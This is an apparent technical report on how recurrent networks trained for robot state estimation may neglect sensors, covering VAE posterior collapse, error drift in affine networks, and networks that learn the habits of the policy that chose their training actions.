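A network may learn the less useful input first. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which the network first learns the input that lowers the loss less, and calls this superficial modality preference. In the corridor, a network might therefore rely on the commands even if the camera could lower the loss further.

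Longer training slowly repairs the neglect in the small model. However, *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition* (2025) cites evidence that networks can't recover information they miss early in training, and *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) cites a theoretical result that an early phase of learning from one input can leave a lasting bias, which adjusting gradients doesn't fully correct. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) shows a similar effect of training order in large models that handle text and images. The longer a model trained on text alone before it received images, the less active its visual layers were afterwards and the less it attended to image content.

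Most remedies slow the favoured input or speed up the other one. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) pauses the faster input before joint training begins. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) uses separate probes to detect imbalance, arguing that most methods rely on signals tied to the joint loss, which the dominant input distorts. *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning* (2025), however, argues that the best training is unbalanced, in a way that depends on each input's variance. A Kalman filter also weights its prediction and its reading unequally, so equal use would be a strange target for the corridor. *MOSAIC* (2026) reports that researchers have tested such remedies mostly on single classification tasks with sound and video, so their value for state estimation is largely unknown.

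### Posterior collapse in text autoencoders

The best-studied case in recurrent networks is a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on text. A VAE has an encoder, which reads an input $x$ and outputs a probability distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over a short vector $z$, the latent code. Its decoder tries to reproduce the input from a code drawn from that distribution. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, used sentences as inputs and LSTMs for both parts. The decoder predicts each word from the code and the previous words, and in training it receives the true previous words (teacher forcing). The previous words and the code correspond roughly to the commands and the camera image in the corridor example.

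Training maximizes a lower bound on the log-probability of the data:

$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - D_{KL}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The first term measures how well the decoder reproduces the sentence. The second, the KL term, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed prior $p(z)$, usually a standard bell curve. The KL term is zero only if the two distributions are identical. An average KL term of zero therefore means the encoder outputs the same distribution for every sentence, and the decoder receives random noise. Researchers call this posterior collapse.

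A KL term above zero doesn't prove that the code is informative. Averaged over the data, the term splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)\right] = I_q(x; z) + D_{KL}\left(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

Only the first part, the mutual information, measures what the code reveals about the sentence.

Bowman and colleagues found that nearly all straightforward training runs collapsed. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, a plain LSTM without a code had a loss of 100. Their best VAE, trained with two remedies described below, had a loss of 101, of which the KL term made up 2. The same type of encoder learned a far more informative code when the decoder was given no previous words, which are an easier source of information. The KL term rose to 15, and the VAE's loss rose to only 125, while the plain LSTM's rose to 135.

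The VAE is only partly comparable to the corridor example because its KL term penalizes it for using its code, whereas a robot's network is not penalized for using its observations. A strong decoder may also be able to model the sentences without a code, which would make the code nearly redundant. To show that a network neglects a useful input, one has to find a better solution that ordinary training misses.

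He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, found one. They rewrote the bound as

$$\log p(x) - D_{KL}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\right)$$

where $p(z \mid x)$ is the distribution over codes that the current decoder implies for a sentence. In an experiment with artificial data, the decoder began to use the code for some sentences early in training, but the encoder lagged behind and kept giving every sentence nearly the same distribution. This mismatch lowers the bound. The decoder can remove it by ignoring the code, and after that almost no gradient reaches the encoder.

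Their remedy is to update the encoder repeatedly before each decoder update, until the bound stops improving. They return to normal training when the mutual information stops rising, usually within five passes through the data. On Yahoo questions and answers, the new procedure lowered the loss from 329.0 to 328.2 and raised the KL term from 0.0 to 5.6. On Yelp reviews, it lowered the loss from 358.3 to 356.9 and raised the KL term from 0.0 to 3.4. So ordinary training had missed better solutions that used the code, but they lowered the loss by less than half a percent. On Yahoo, a plain LSTM still did slightly better, with a loss of 328.0.

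### Remedies for collapse and their limits

Bowman and colleagues used two remedies together, KL annealing and word dropout. KL annealing gradually raises the weight of the KL term from zero to one, so at first the model is not penalised for storing information in the code. The KL term typically rose sharply early in training, fell once the penalty took effect, and later rose slowly again. Word dropout replaces some of the previous words with a placeholder, which makes the decoder depend more on the code. The equivalent in the corridor would be to hide some of the commands.

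Annealing did not prevent collapse in tests by He and colleagues, where annealed VAEs ended with a KL term of 0.0 on both Yahoo and Yelp. On Yelp, the KL term grew during the warm-up, but one of its two parts, the mutual information, stayed small, so the code never became informative. Keeping the KL weight at 0.2 throughout gave a KL term of 19.1 on Yahoo, but the loss of 332.2 was worse than the collapsed model's. *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) reports that with a weight of 0.001, the model behaves like an ordinary autoencoder. Very small weights tend to give good reconstructions but poorer new sentences.

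Word dropout also has a drawback, because it removes information the decoder could have used. Even when they hid every previous word, Bowman and colleagues could not train a model whose KL term was larger than its reconstruction loss.

The extra encoder updates made training take 2.2 times as long on Yahoo and 3.7 times as long on Yelp. Limiting them to ten per round left a KL term of only 1.1 on Yelp. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) avoids the extra training time by normalizing the encoder's output across each batch of examples.

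*λ-VAE* (2026) states that posterior collapse occurs to some degree in most practical VAE training, and criticizes earlier remedies for changing the whole objective when the problem develops separately in each dimension of the code. The cause of collapse is disputed. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive a threshold for collapse, which occurs when the decoder's assumed noise variance exceeds the variance of the data along their most variable direction. They conclude that collapse is "not merely an optimization failure". Beyond that threshold, faster encoder updates would presumably not help, because the collapsed state is stable under the objective.

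### Recurrent networks trained with and without feedback

Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, studied recurrent networks that act on the world, unlike VAEs and image classifiers. Their network has to push a mass along a line until it rests at a target. The mass's state consists of its position and velocity, but the network receives only the position, so it has to work out the velocity from earlier steps.

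One study trained identical networks of 100 units in two ways. In closed-loop training, the network's output moves a mass, and the mass's new position is the network's next input. In open-loop training, the network receives random inputs that its output doesn't affect, and it learns to copy the outputs of a teacher network that has already mastered the task.

The closed-loop network learned in three stages. The loss first fell quickly as the network learned to push against the mass's current displacement, which requires no memory. This rule makes the mass swing ever more widely. If the push is $k$ times the displacement, each step multiplies the size of the swings by $\sqrt{1+k}$. With $k = 0.01$, the swings grow by only 28% over a 50-step training run, but twelvefold over 500 steps. The loss then plateaued while the network built an internal estimate of velocity. The plateau ended when the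 network could keep the mass stable. In the last stage, the loss fell again as the movements became fast and smooth.

The open-loop network improved similarly at first, but when Ger and Barak tested it with feedback, its loss rose to a sharp peak before recovering. Over the whole of training, its training loss fell by about one order of magnitude, while its loss in the closed-loop test fell by about four as its control of the mass went from very bad to good. They saw a similar peak in a second task, where networks had to follow a moving target.

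Neither network ignored its observations, so the study is not a case of action-only tracking. The early rule has the opposite fault, because it uses only the latest observation and no memory. But the study does show that gradient descent in a recurrent network finds a simple rule first, and that the loss can then plateau for a long time before the network learns to estimate a hidden part of the state. Longer training episodes favoured long-term stability and shorter ones favoured immediate control, much as longer sequences helped the disc-tracking filters learn to use their images. The mathematical analysis assumes linear networks and exact gradients, and the mass moves without noise, so the study does not show how the stages would change if the pushes sometimes misfired.

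## What happens to the estimate when noise is added

On clean data, a network that ignores its sensor loses no accuracy. Its errors appear when something disturbs the run, and their size depends on the disturbance.

### Four disturbances in the corridor

Besides sensor noise and execution noise, two other disturbances can affect a run. The robot may start away from the dock, say a metre further along. Or a steady slip may make every move fall short by the same small amount, perhaps because a worn wheel is smaller than the program assumes.

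Let $e_t = x_t - \hat{x}_t$ be the error of the estimate after step $t$. In action-only tracking, each failure of a move goes straight into the error and stays there:

$$e_t = e_{t-1} + w_{t-1}$$

A filter with a constant gain $K$ keeps only a fraction $1-K$ of that error at each step, but lets in some sensor noise:

$$e_t = (1-K)(e_{t-1} + w_{t-1}) - K v_t$$

For observation copying, the error is $-v_t$. The table gives typical errors in metres for a filter with a settled gain of 0.095, which suits execution noise of $q = 0.01$ and sensor noise of $r = 1$. The last two rows show only the error that the disturbance adds.

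| Disturbance | Action-only tracking | Observation copying | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise triples, from 1 m to 3 m | No effect | Rises from 1 to 3 | Rises from 0.31 to 0.70 |
| Execution noise of 10 cm per move | 1.0 after 100 moves, 3.2 after 1,000 | No effect | Stays near 0.31 |
| Start wrong by 1 m | 1 for the whole run | No effect | 0.37 after 10 moves, under 0.01 after 50 |
| Slip of 1 cm per move | 1.0 after 100 moves, 10 after 1,000 | No effect | Levels off at 0.095 |

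Random errors partly cancel, so execution noise makes the error of action-only tracking grow with the square root of the number of moves. Errors from a steady slip don't cancel, so their total grows in proportion to the number of moves. The slip is a tenth the size of the random error on a single move, but after 100 moves the two accumulated errors are equal. The filter's error from the slip stops growing at $(1-K) \times 0.01 / K$, or about 0.095 metres, because each correction then removes as much error as the next slip adds.

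How quickly the filter recovers from a wrong start depends on how certain its designer was about the start. A filter designed for an exactly known start begins with a gain of 0.0099. After ten moves, it would still have 62 centimetres of the original one-metre error, instead of 37.

Action-only tracking can look better than a filter in a test that adds noise only to the sensors, because sensor noise doesn't affect it. Suppose a tester triples the sensor noise on runs of 20 moves from the dock. The typical final error of action-only tracking stays at 0.45 metres, while the filter with a fixed gain has an error of 0.70 metres. On runs of 1,000 moves, the error of action-only tracking grows to 3.2 metres, while the filter's is still 0.70. A filter that lowered its gain to suit the noisier sensor would beat both at either length.

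### Errors that arise inside the network

These figures assume that action-only tracking adds up the commands perfectly. A trained network does so only approximately, and its hidden state can drift even when every move succeeds. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) explain when a network can remove this drift in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*.

The networks receive a starting state and a sequence of moves, with no observations. In one task, the state is a position on a ring of six cells. In another, it is parity, or whether a switch has flipped an odd or even number of times. In a third, it is the order of three objects, which the inputs rearrange. The network must output the current state after every input.

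The theorem concerns affine networks, whose update for a given input $u$ multiplies the old hidden state by a matrix and adds a vector:

$$h_t = A(u_t)\,h_{t-1} + d(u_t)$$

Many recent designs for long sequences, including Mamba and other state-space models, have this form because it lets a computer process the steps in parallel. LSTMs and GRUs don't have it, since their gates depend on the previous hidden state.

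Take a sequence of inputs that puts every state back where it was, such as six single steps around the ring. The combined update is also affine, $F(h) = Ah + d$. Suppose that the network represents state $g$ by the vector $c_g$ and tracks perfectly, so that $F(c_g) = c_g$ for every state. Subtracting this equation for one state from the same equation for another gives

$$A(c_g - c_{g'}) = c_g - c_{g'}$$

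The matrix therefore leaves the difference between any two states unchanged, and also every combination of such differences. If the hidden state is off by an error $\delta$ in one of these directions, then

$$F(c_g + \delta) = c_g + \delta$$

The error returns at full size. An affine network can't shrink such an error without also shrinking the differences it uses to tell the states apart.

A real network only approximates $F$, and makes a small new error $\eta_j$ each time around. Along the directions that separate states, the total error is

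$$e(t) = e(0) + \sum_{j=0}^{t-1} \eta_j$$

The same equation describes action-only tracking in the corridor. An initial error persists, and a consistent error in the update builds up with each step, as steady slip does. If neighbouring cells are a metre apart and the estimate drifts by a centimetre per step, it is closer to the wrong cell after about 50 steps.

A nonlinear network can avoid this because its update can behave differently near different states. It can shrink small deviations from each $c_g$, much as rounding turns both 3.9 and 4.1 into 4, while keeping the states themselves apart. The theorem allows this correction but doesn't guarantee that training will produce it.

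To test the theory, Chung and colleagues trained networks on sequences that started at two steps and grew to at most 60, then tested them on sequences of 100 to 1,000 steps. They made 81 training runs for each design, task and number of layers, with different settings and random seeds. The table shows the longest tests on which the best network was at least 90% accurate, first for one layer and then for two. A dash means the network never mastered the training lengths.

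| Network | Update | Parity | Ring of six | Order of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network with tanh | Nonlinear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Gates depend on hidden state | Nonlinear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Gates depend only on input | Affine | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | Affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
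| Negative Mamba | Affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Mamba-3 | Affine | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| Mamba | Affine | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |

Several affine networks reached 1,000 steps on parity, but parity is a weak test. With only two states, an uncorrected error can flip its sign at every switch and stay within a wide margin. The input-gated network in the last column also reached 1,000 steps, but with the same settings it averaged only 467 over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 462. Both nonlinear networks reached 1,000 on every seed.

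The theory also predicts when an affine network will fail. For each step, Chung and colleagues compare how far hidden states for the same symbolic state scatter around their average with the smallest distance between two such averages, both measured as the output layer receives them:

$$\rho(t) = \frac{\text{spread}(t)}{\text{separation}(t)}$$

They call this ratio $q(t) = R(t)/M(t)$, but this report uses $\rho$ to avoid confusion with the execution noise $q$. Below 0.5, a typical hidden state is closer to its own average than to any other. Among the networks that learned to order three objects and later crossed this threshold, the crossing time correlated strongly with the longest sequence they could handle, with a coefficient of 0.87 on logarithmic scales. Networks usually failed only after crossing it. At the longest length a network could handle, the median ratio was 0.97, which means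 the spread was about as large as the separation.

Another experiment added a small random error to the hidden state at step 20. In the tanh network, about five millionths of the error remained at step 1,000. In Mamba, the error shrank to about a quarter of its original size by step 60, but only because Mamba's whole memory decays, including the differences between states. The input-gated network amplified the error about 400 billion times by step 500, but it was still accurate at that length because the distances between its states had also grown.

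Nonlinearity alone is not enough. One-layer networks using tanh or any of four other nonlinear functions reached 1,000 steps on the three-object task, but those using either of two nonlinear operations that only rescale the whole hidden state failed. Chung and colleagues tested a simplified gated network instead of a full LSTM or GRU, and only on tasks with a small, finite set of states.

### What only an observation can correct

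The moves in these tasks never fail, so every error comes from the network itself. Suppose instead that the robot on the ring is in cell 4 and receives a command to advance, but its wheels spin in place. A nonlinear network still updates its hidden state to the vector for cell 5 and removes any small deviation from that vector. The hidden state then represents cell 5 very accurately, although the robot is still in cell 4.

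If each single-cell move has a 1% chance of failing, there is about a 37% chance that 100 moves all succeed. A network with a perfect memory and no sensor would therefore identify the right cell about 37% of the time, and no other rule that uses only the commands could do noticeably better. The commands are the same whether or not a move fails, so only an observation can reveal the failure.

Removing small deviations can even interfere with filtering. In the earlier example with numbered cells, a second reading of "4" raised the probability of cell 4 from 0.47 to 0.75. If the network had rounded its belief to "certainly cell 5" after the first reading, the second could not have changed it. To combine several weak readings, the network has to preserve its uncertainty from one reading to the next.

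When positions are continuous, a nonlinear network can't round away errors along the corridor either, because 5.01 metres is as valid a position as 5.00. It needs the range sensor to correct errors from its own arithmetic as well as from failed moves.

None of this counts against linear filters. A Kalman filter with constant gain is itself affine:

$$\hat{x}_t = (1-K)(\hat{x}_{t-1} + a_{t-1}) + K o_t$$

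Old errors in the estimate still shrink by a factor of $1-K$. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that a single sequence of inputs preserves every state. Inputs that include range readings don't meet that assumption, because the same readings can't fit every position. A reading of 4 metres pulls every estimate towards 4 metres, so the estimates converge.

### How long current models last without observations

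Simulated air hockey is a clean test of how well a network carries a state forward without observing it. In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (Fan and Obst, 2026), a robot arm defends a goal against a single shot. The puck is visible for 100 milliseconds and then hidden for up to 500 milliseconds, or 25 control steps. Many shots come in pairs that pass through nearly the same point when tracking stops but continue to opposite sides of the goal, so only the earlier observations show which way the arm should move.

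Fan and Obst first trained DreamerV3, an agent with a recurrent model of its environment. It saved 96.9% of shots during a 400-millisecond blackout, compared with 33.3% for a policy without memory. In a separate run, they erased its recurrent state when tracking failed, and its save rate fell from 96.0% to 50.2%. They then trained smaller networks to imitate the agent. At 400 milliseconds, a network with a purely linear memory saved 98.3%, a GRU 97.8%, and a network that received the last ten puck observations 86.0%. At 500 milliseconds, the recurrent networks still saved 94.0% to 95.9%.

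The linear memory did well despite the theorem about affine networks, probably because errors have little time to build up over 25 steps and the hidden puck's motion is almost predictable. The puck slides at a nearly constant speed and changes direction only when it hits a wall. Fan and Obst expect nonlinear memory to become necessary when hidden objects can change their behaviour, for instance through an opponent's decisions.

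They also added 5 millimetres of noise to the visible puck positions. During a 400-millisecond blackout, the linear network then saved 98.5% and the GRU 92.9%. This noise affected only the sensors, and the simulator is deterministic, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the puck or the arm moved unpredictably during the blackout. In the corridor, execution noise of 10 centimetres per move would raise a filter's typical error from 0.31 to 0.59 metres over 25 steps without readings.

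In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) ran a similar test with simulated robot arms. A latent world model predicts how a compact description of the camera image will change after each action. They withheld new images for up to 25 control steps while the model kept planning from its own predictions. On four variants of tasks from its training, the model succeeded more than 90% of the time with up to ten steps between images, but failed with 25.

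The ten-step figure is optimistic because the planner also received nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration of the same episode. A policy that maps images and instructions directly to actions stayed below 30% success in this test, but it succeeded only 25% of the time on these tasks even with regular images, so missing observations explain little of its low score. The world model was a transformer with a short history, not a recurrent network.

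A separate experiment removed the subgoals and gave the planner an image of the completed task. When the planner saw only the first camera image and looked five steps ahead, it succeeded in 23% of episodes. Seeing the real outcome after every step raised this to 30%. When it looked 30 steps ahead, new observations raised success from 36% to 52%. With a distant target, a planner that looks only five steps ahead has trouble choosing actions even when it knows the current state. When Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator, success still fell from 92% to 41% as they moved the target from five steps away to twenty. The small gain from new observations when looking five steps ahead therefore doesn't mean that the predictions were accurate enough without them.

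Driving models can also continue for a while without images. In *Neural World Models for Computer Vision*, Hu (2022) describes a model that drives through a simulated roundabout using its own predicted states.

Some agents choose when to disregard a sensor. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) use DreamerV3's surprise, which measures how much the state inferred from an observation differs from the state predicted without it. When surprise is abnormally high, their multi-sensor agent searches for the subset of sensors that agrees best with its prediction. In driving simulations with faulty sensors, this method preserved performance better than the alternatives they tested.

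If an action fails, the prediction will be wrong, and a working sensor will cause surprise because it shows the failure. An agent that prefers the sensor closest to its prediction might then discard the evidence it needs. Zollicoffer and colleagues did not test this case, since they corrupted only sensors and always left at least one intact. Their method for a single sensor should be safer here. It rejects an image when the model can't reconstruct it well without any history, so it could still accept a clear image of an unexpected position.

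### Training with execution noise

One remedy is to make some moves fail during training, so that the observations are no longer redundant. This works only if the network receives the commanded move rather than the actual displacement. If the simulator changes a half-metre move to 0.4 metres and reports 0.4 to the network, the actions still determine the position.

Whether there is any noise matters more than how much there is. Suppose training sets a corridor filter's gain to the best value for its training data, and the gain then stays fixed. With a sensor noise of one metre, the filter's typical error after many moves is as follows.

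| Execution noise in training | Resulting gain | Error if later moves are exact | Error if later moves are off by 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 3.2 m after 1,000 moves, still growing |
| 1 cm | 0.010 | 0.07 m | 0.71 m |
| 10 cm | 0.095 | 0.22 m | 0.31 m |
| 32 cm | 0.27 | 0.40 m | 0.41 m |
| 1 m | 0.62 | 0.67 m | 0.67 m |

Adding even a tenth of the right amount of noise keeps the error bounded, and adding ten times the right amount gives a similar error. The added noise makes the estimate less accurate when the moves are exact.

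Experiments with real networks give more mixed results. Rosano, Furnari and colleagues (2020), in *On Embodied Visual Navigation in Real Environments Through Habitat*, tested a recurrent policy that steers a simulated robot through an office. At each step, the policy receives a camera image, its previous action and the goal's position relative to the robot's location as estimated by a localisation sensor. The table gives success rates on simulated images, in percent.

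| Noise in the test | Trained without noise | Trained with the same noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | – |
| Large execution noise (20 cm, 20°) | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Large localisation noise (80 cm, 30°) | 18.7 | 41.3 |
| Both | 16.2 | 27.9 |

This policy has the opposite weakness to action-only tracking. It copes quite well with failed moves, since the localisation sensor still gives the true direction of the goal, but does badly when that sensor is noisy. Because the policy already used this feedback, it had less to gain from training with execution noise. When the execution noise was small, training with it slightly reduced success, from 98.9% to 98.2%.

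On real photographs of the office, training with both kinds of noise mostly lowered success, from 78.8% to 62.7% with small noise and from 18.7% to 11.8% with large noise. Rosano and colleagues suggest this is because the task was already harder with real images. Another possible reason is that they froze the image encoder before adding noise. Execution noise encourages a network to use its camera, but with the encoder frozen, the network could only change how it used the existing image features and couldn't learn to extract better ones.

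### Hiding observations during training

Observation dropout, which hides random observations during training, can teach a network either to extract more information from each image it receives or to work without images.

Suppose the moves are off by 10 centimetres and the network receives a reading only after every tenth move. The variance from ten moves builds up between readings, so the best gain rises from 0.095 to 0.27, and the network should rely on each reading nearly three times as much. If the moves are exact and the start is known, the best gain is zero however many readings are missing. Hiding readings then only trains the network to add up the commands more accurately, which makes the shortcut stronger. Combining dropout with execution noise avoids this problem, and the position-correcting GRUs described earlier were trained this way.

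Dropout may also slow an image encoder's learning. If nine in ten images are missing, the encoder has only a tenth as many to learn from, while the commands still arrive at every step. Hiding the easier input, as in word dropout, has the opposite effect.

Sensor dropout as Zollicoffer and colleagues use it is different again, because it hides only some of the sensors. The network can compensate by extracting more information from the rest, whereas a network with no observations has to predict.

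Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, used dropout to teach an agent to predict. At each step, the agent saw either the real environment, with some probability, or an observation that its internal model generated from the previous observation and action. It received no signal to distinguish the two. They trained the agent only for reward, not for the accuracy of the model's predictions.

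In the main task, the agent had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it. It succeeded when it saw only 10% of the real frames, and about half the time when it saw 5%. With frames this rare, the internal model often learned enough about the cart's motion that a new policy trained entirely inside the model could swing up the real pole, though it usually balanced the pole only briefly. When real frames were more common, the agent didn't need an internal model and never learned one.

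The same experiment also shows that such learning can be selective. The model mainly learned the harder swinging phase, because an occasional real frame is enough to keep the pole balanced once it is nearly upright. Freeman and colleagues built the agent so that every real frame completely replaced the prediction, which amounts to a gain of 1. An ordinary recurrent network has no such rule and must learn how much weight to give an observation after a gap.

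### Networks that come to need their training noise

Researchers also add noise to the neurons themselves, to imitate the brain or to prevent overfitting. Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026), in *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, found that where the noise enters affects whether the network works best with the noise switched off after training.

Each neuron adds up its inputs and passes the total through an activation function. Networks trained with enough noise added before this function later performed best with noise present, often at about the training level. Networks trained with noise added after the function performed best with none. In path integration, where a network has to work out its position from only speed and heading, networks also performed best with noise, at somewhat below the training level.

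Noise can shift a neuron's average output. ReLU, a common activation function, passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a neuron's total input averages zero and has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, its average output is about 0.04, whereas without noise the output is zero. During training, the rest of the network learns to compensate for the extra 0.04, so removing the noise leaves a systematic error.

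Training also moves neurons toward this bend, because cutting off half the noise makes their output less variable. Noise added after the activation function doesn't pass through the bend, so operating there has no such benefit. Eckstein and Srinivasan confirmed the explanation in networks that compute simple functions, where the calculated shifts closely matched the errors without noise.

This internal noise is separate from sensor noise and execution noise, and it doesn't make a robot's moves less reliable. But it can confuse a comparison between clean and noisy tests. If a tester switches it off along with the other disturbances, a path-integrating network may do worse on the clean test for a reason unrelated to its observations.

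## When the network infers the state from the habits of whoever chose the actions

An action determines where the robot goes next, but it can also be a clue to where the robot was when the action was chosen. If the behaviour policy (the rule, person or program that chose the actions in the training data) drives fast in hallways and slowly in small rooms, a fast command suggests a hallway. A recurrent network can learn this habit and use the commands to infer the robot's location as well as its movement. Its estimates are then accurate only while the same policy chooses the actions.

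### What an action reveals about the place

Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in a hallway or a small room, and its camera images look the same in both. The behaviour policy gives the command "fast" 90% of the time in the hallway and 20% of the time in the room, choosing afresh at each step. After one fast command, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{hallway} \mid \text{fast}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.82$$

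The robot's location is initially uncertain by one bit, and a single command removes 0.40 bits of that on average, so training rewards a network for learning the driver's habit. The table shows the probability that the robot is in the hallway after several fast commands in a row, assuming it does not change location. The last two columns give the correct values for two new drivers.

| Fast commands | Network trained on the original driver | New driver, fast half the time everywhere | New driver, fast 20% of the time in the hallway and 90% in the room |
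|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

With the last driver, the network assigns almost all its probability to the wrong place after three commands, even though the building, motors and camera are the same as before. If the robot is in the room, the network's log-loss is 6.5 bits, compared with one bit for a network that ignored the habit. Making some moves fail would not reveal this error, because the network may have learned correctly what each command does.

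A standard filter doesn't use this kind of evidence. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) sets out the usual derivation, in which the latest action does not change the belief about the state before it, once the filter has taken the earlier observations into account. That is correct if the policy chose the action at random or from the same history that the filter has. It is wrong if the policy had extra information, such as a better sensor. The belief about the earlier state should then become

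$$p(s_{t-1} \mid \text{history}, a_{t-1}) \propto \pi(a_{t-1} \mid s_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s_{t-1})$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$. If that probability is the same in every state, the factor cancels and the action reveals nothing about the place.

A network might learn the policy's habits even when the policy had no information that the network lacks. If a driver steers by the same camera images that the network receives, each command is a short summary of an image. The command adds no information to the image, but it is much easier to learn from than thousands of pixels.

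Actions are sound evidence of the state when the policy is known. In *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions*, Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026) estimated the position and velocity of a simulated aircraft from its steering commands alone as it tried to stay near a target. Their Kalman-type filter contained the aircraft's equations of motion and its control policy, and compared each command with the one expected from the policy at the estimated state. The starting estimate was typically wrong by 50 metres in each direction. After 200 seconds the median error was 3.85 metres, excluding the 32% of flights in which the estimate diverged.

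They then trained a second policy with an extra reward for being easy to track, which cut the median error to 1.29 metres and barely affected how well the aircraft performed its task. An engineer could adapt such a filter to a new pilot by replacing the policy inside it. This isn't possible with a network that has learned the old pilot's habits, because its weights contain no separate policy to replace.

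The habit can also mislead a network if the same driving program starts to act on the network's own estimates. Suppose the network assigns the hallway a probability of 0.6 based on the images, so the program issues a "fast" command. The network treats this command as evidence and raises the probability to 0.87, then to 0.97 after a second "fast" command, even though the commands are based on its own earlier estimates and add no new information about the building.

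### A change of policy in a maze

In *Differentiable Particle Filters*, Jonschkowski, Rastogi and Brock (2018) tested how a trained network performs when the policy changes. Their simulated robot had to work out its position and heading in a maze from an unknown start. They used three mazes from DeepMind Lab, a 3D simulator, and removed all objects and distinctive wall textures so that many places looked alike.

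At each step, the models received a 24-by-24-pixel colour image with added noise. They also received odometry as the action, which gave the change in position and heading since the previous step, with random errors of about 10%. The researchers collected 1,000 runs of 100 steps for each maze, and they trained the models on stretches of 20 steps.

Two policies drove the robot:

- **Policy A** headed for open space, which it found with a depth camera.
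- **Policy B** used the robot's true position to follow the shortest path to a randomly chosen goal.

Both took a random action 10% of the time. The models received neither the depth readings nor the true position, so the actions could contain evidence about location that was missing from the images.

One model was an LSTM network that joined the output of an image encoder to the action and passed both through two LSTM layers of 512 units. The other was a differentiable particle filter with the same image encoder. Like the filters that Kloss and colleagues trained, it had built-in steps for predicting and correcting, and learned the models that those steps use.

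An estimate counted as an error if it missed the true state by more than the length of an average step. In maze 2, with policy A throughout, the LSTM had an error rate of 6.0% and the filter 1.6%. This filter had the robot's equations of motion built in. When it had to learn them, its error rate was 2.7%, still lower than the LSTM's. In every maze, the filter matched the LSTM's final accuracy with an eighth of the training runs.

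Jonschkowski and colleagues then changed the policy between training and testing in maze 2:

| Training policy | Test policy | LSTM error rate | Filter error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| A | B | Over 80% | 5% |
| B | A | Over 80% | 26% |

They conclude that the LSTM had learned to infer the state from the policy's choice of action. The LSTM does not distinguish between actions and observations, and "fits to any information that improves state estimation". Their example is a robot that moves faster in a long hallway than in a small room.

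This is the most direct evidence that an ordinary recurrent network can fail this way, but it doesn't fully isolate the cause. A new policy also changes the order in which the robot sees places, so unfamiliar sequences of images may account for some of the LSTM's errors. They probably don't account for all of them, because the filter performed much better with the same images and the same type of encoder. The study did not include an LSTM trained without the actions, which would have separated the two causes. The study also doesn't show that the LSTM ignored its images, since the network may have relied on a combination of image and habit that stopped working when the habit changed.

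### How the filter's structure blocks the inference

In the differentiable particle filter, the action and the observation have separate jobs. For particle $i$, one of the filter's sample states,

$$s_t^{[i]} = s_{t-1}^{[i]} + m\left(s_{t-1}^{[i]}, \hat{a}_{t-1}^{[i]}\right), \qquad w_t^{[i]} = \ell\left(o_t, s_t^{[i]}\right)$$

The function $m$ moves the particle according to $\hat{a}$, a copy of the action altered slightly to allow for odometry errors. The function $\ell$ then gives the particle a weight $w$ according to how well the new observation fits the particle's state. The filter copies particles with high weights and drops those with low weights.

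In the hallway example, a fast command moves every particle forward by the same amount. Half the particles are in the hallway both before and after the command, whatever the training driver's habits were. Only an image can change the proportions, because the action is not an input to $\ell$.

The barrier is incomplete when the filter learns its own equations of motion, because $m$ is then a network that receives both the particle's state and the action. That network could in principle push particles towards places where the training policy often chose that action. The study doesn't report a separate test of this under a changed policy.

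The other gap is in the observation model, which also learns from data that the policy collected. For one image of a wall, the trained model favoured dead ends, because under policy A the robot mostly faced walls at dead ends, just before turning round. This preference would be misleading under a policy that often stopped the robot in front of other walls.

Jonschkowski and colleagues attribute the filter's 26% error rate to images from unfamiliar places. Policy A visited the places that policy B visited, but B did not visit all of A's, so a filter trained on B had to judge images from places it had not seen. They found the same difficulty when they trained the filter's parts separately, which suggests that training them together had not taught the filter a habit of policy B.

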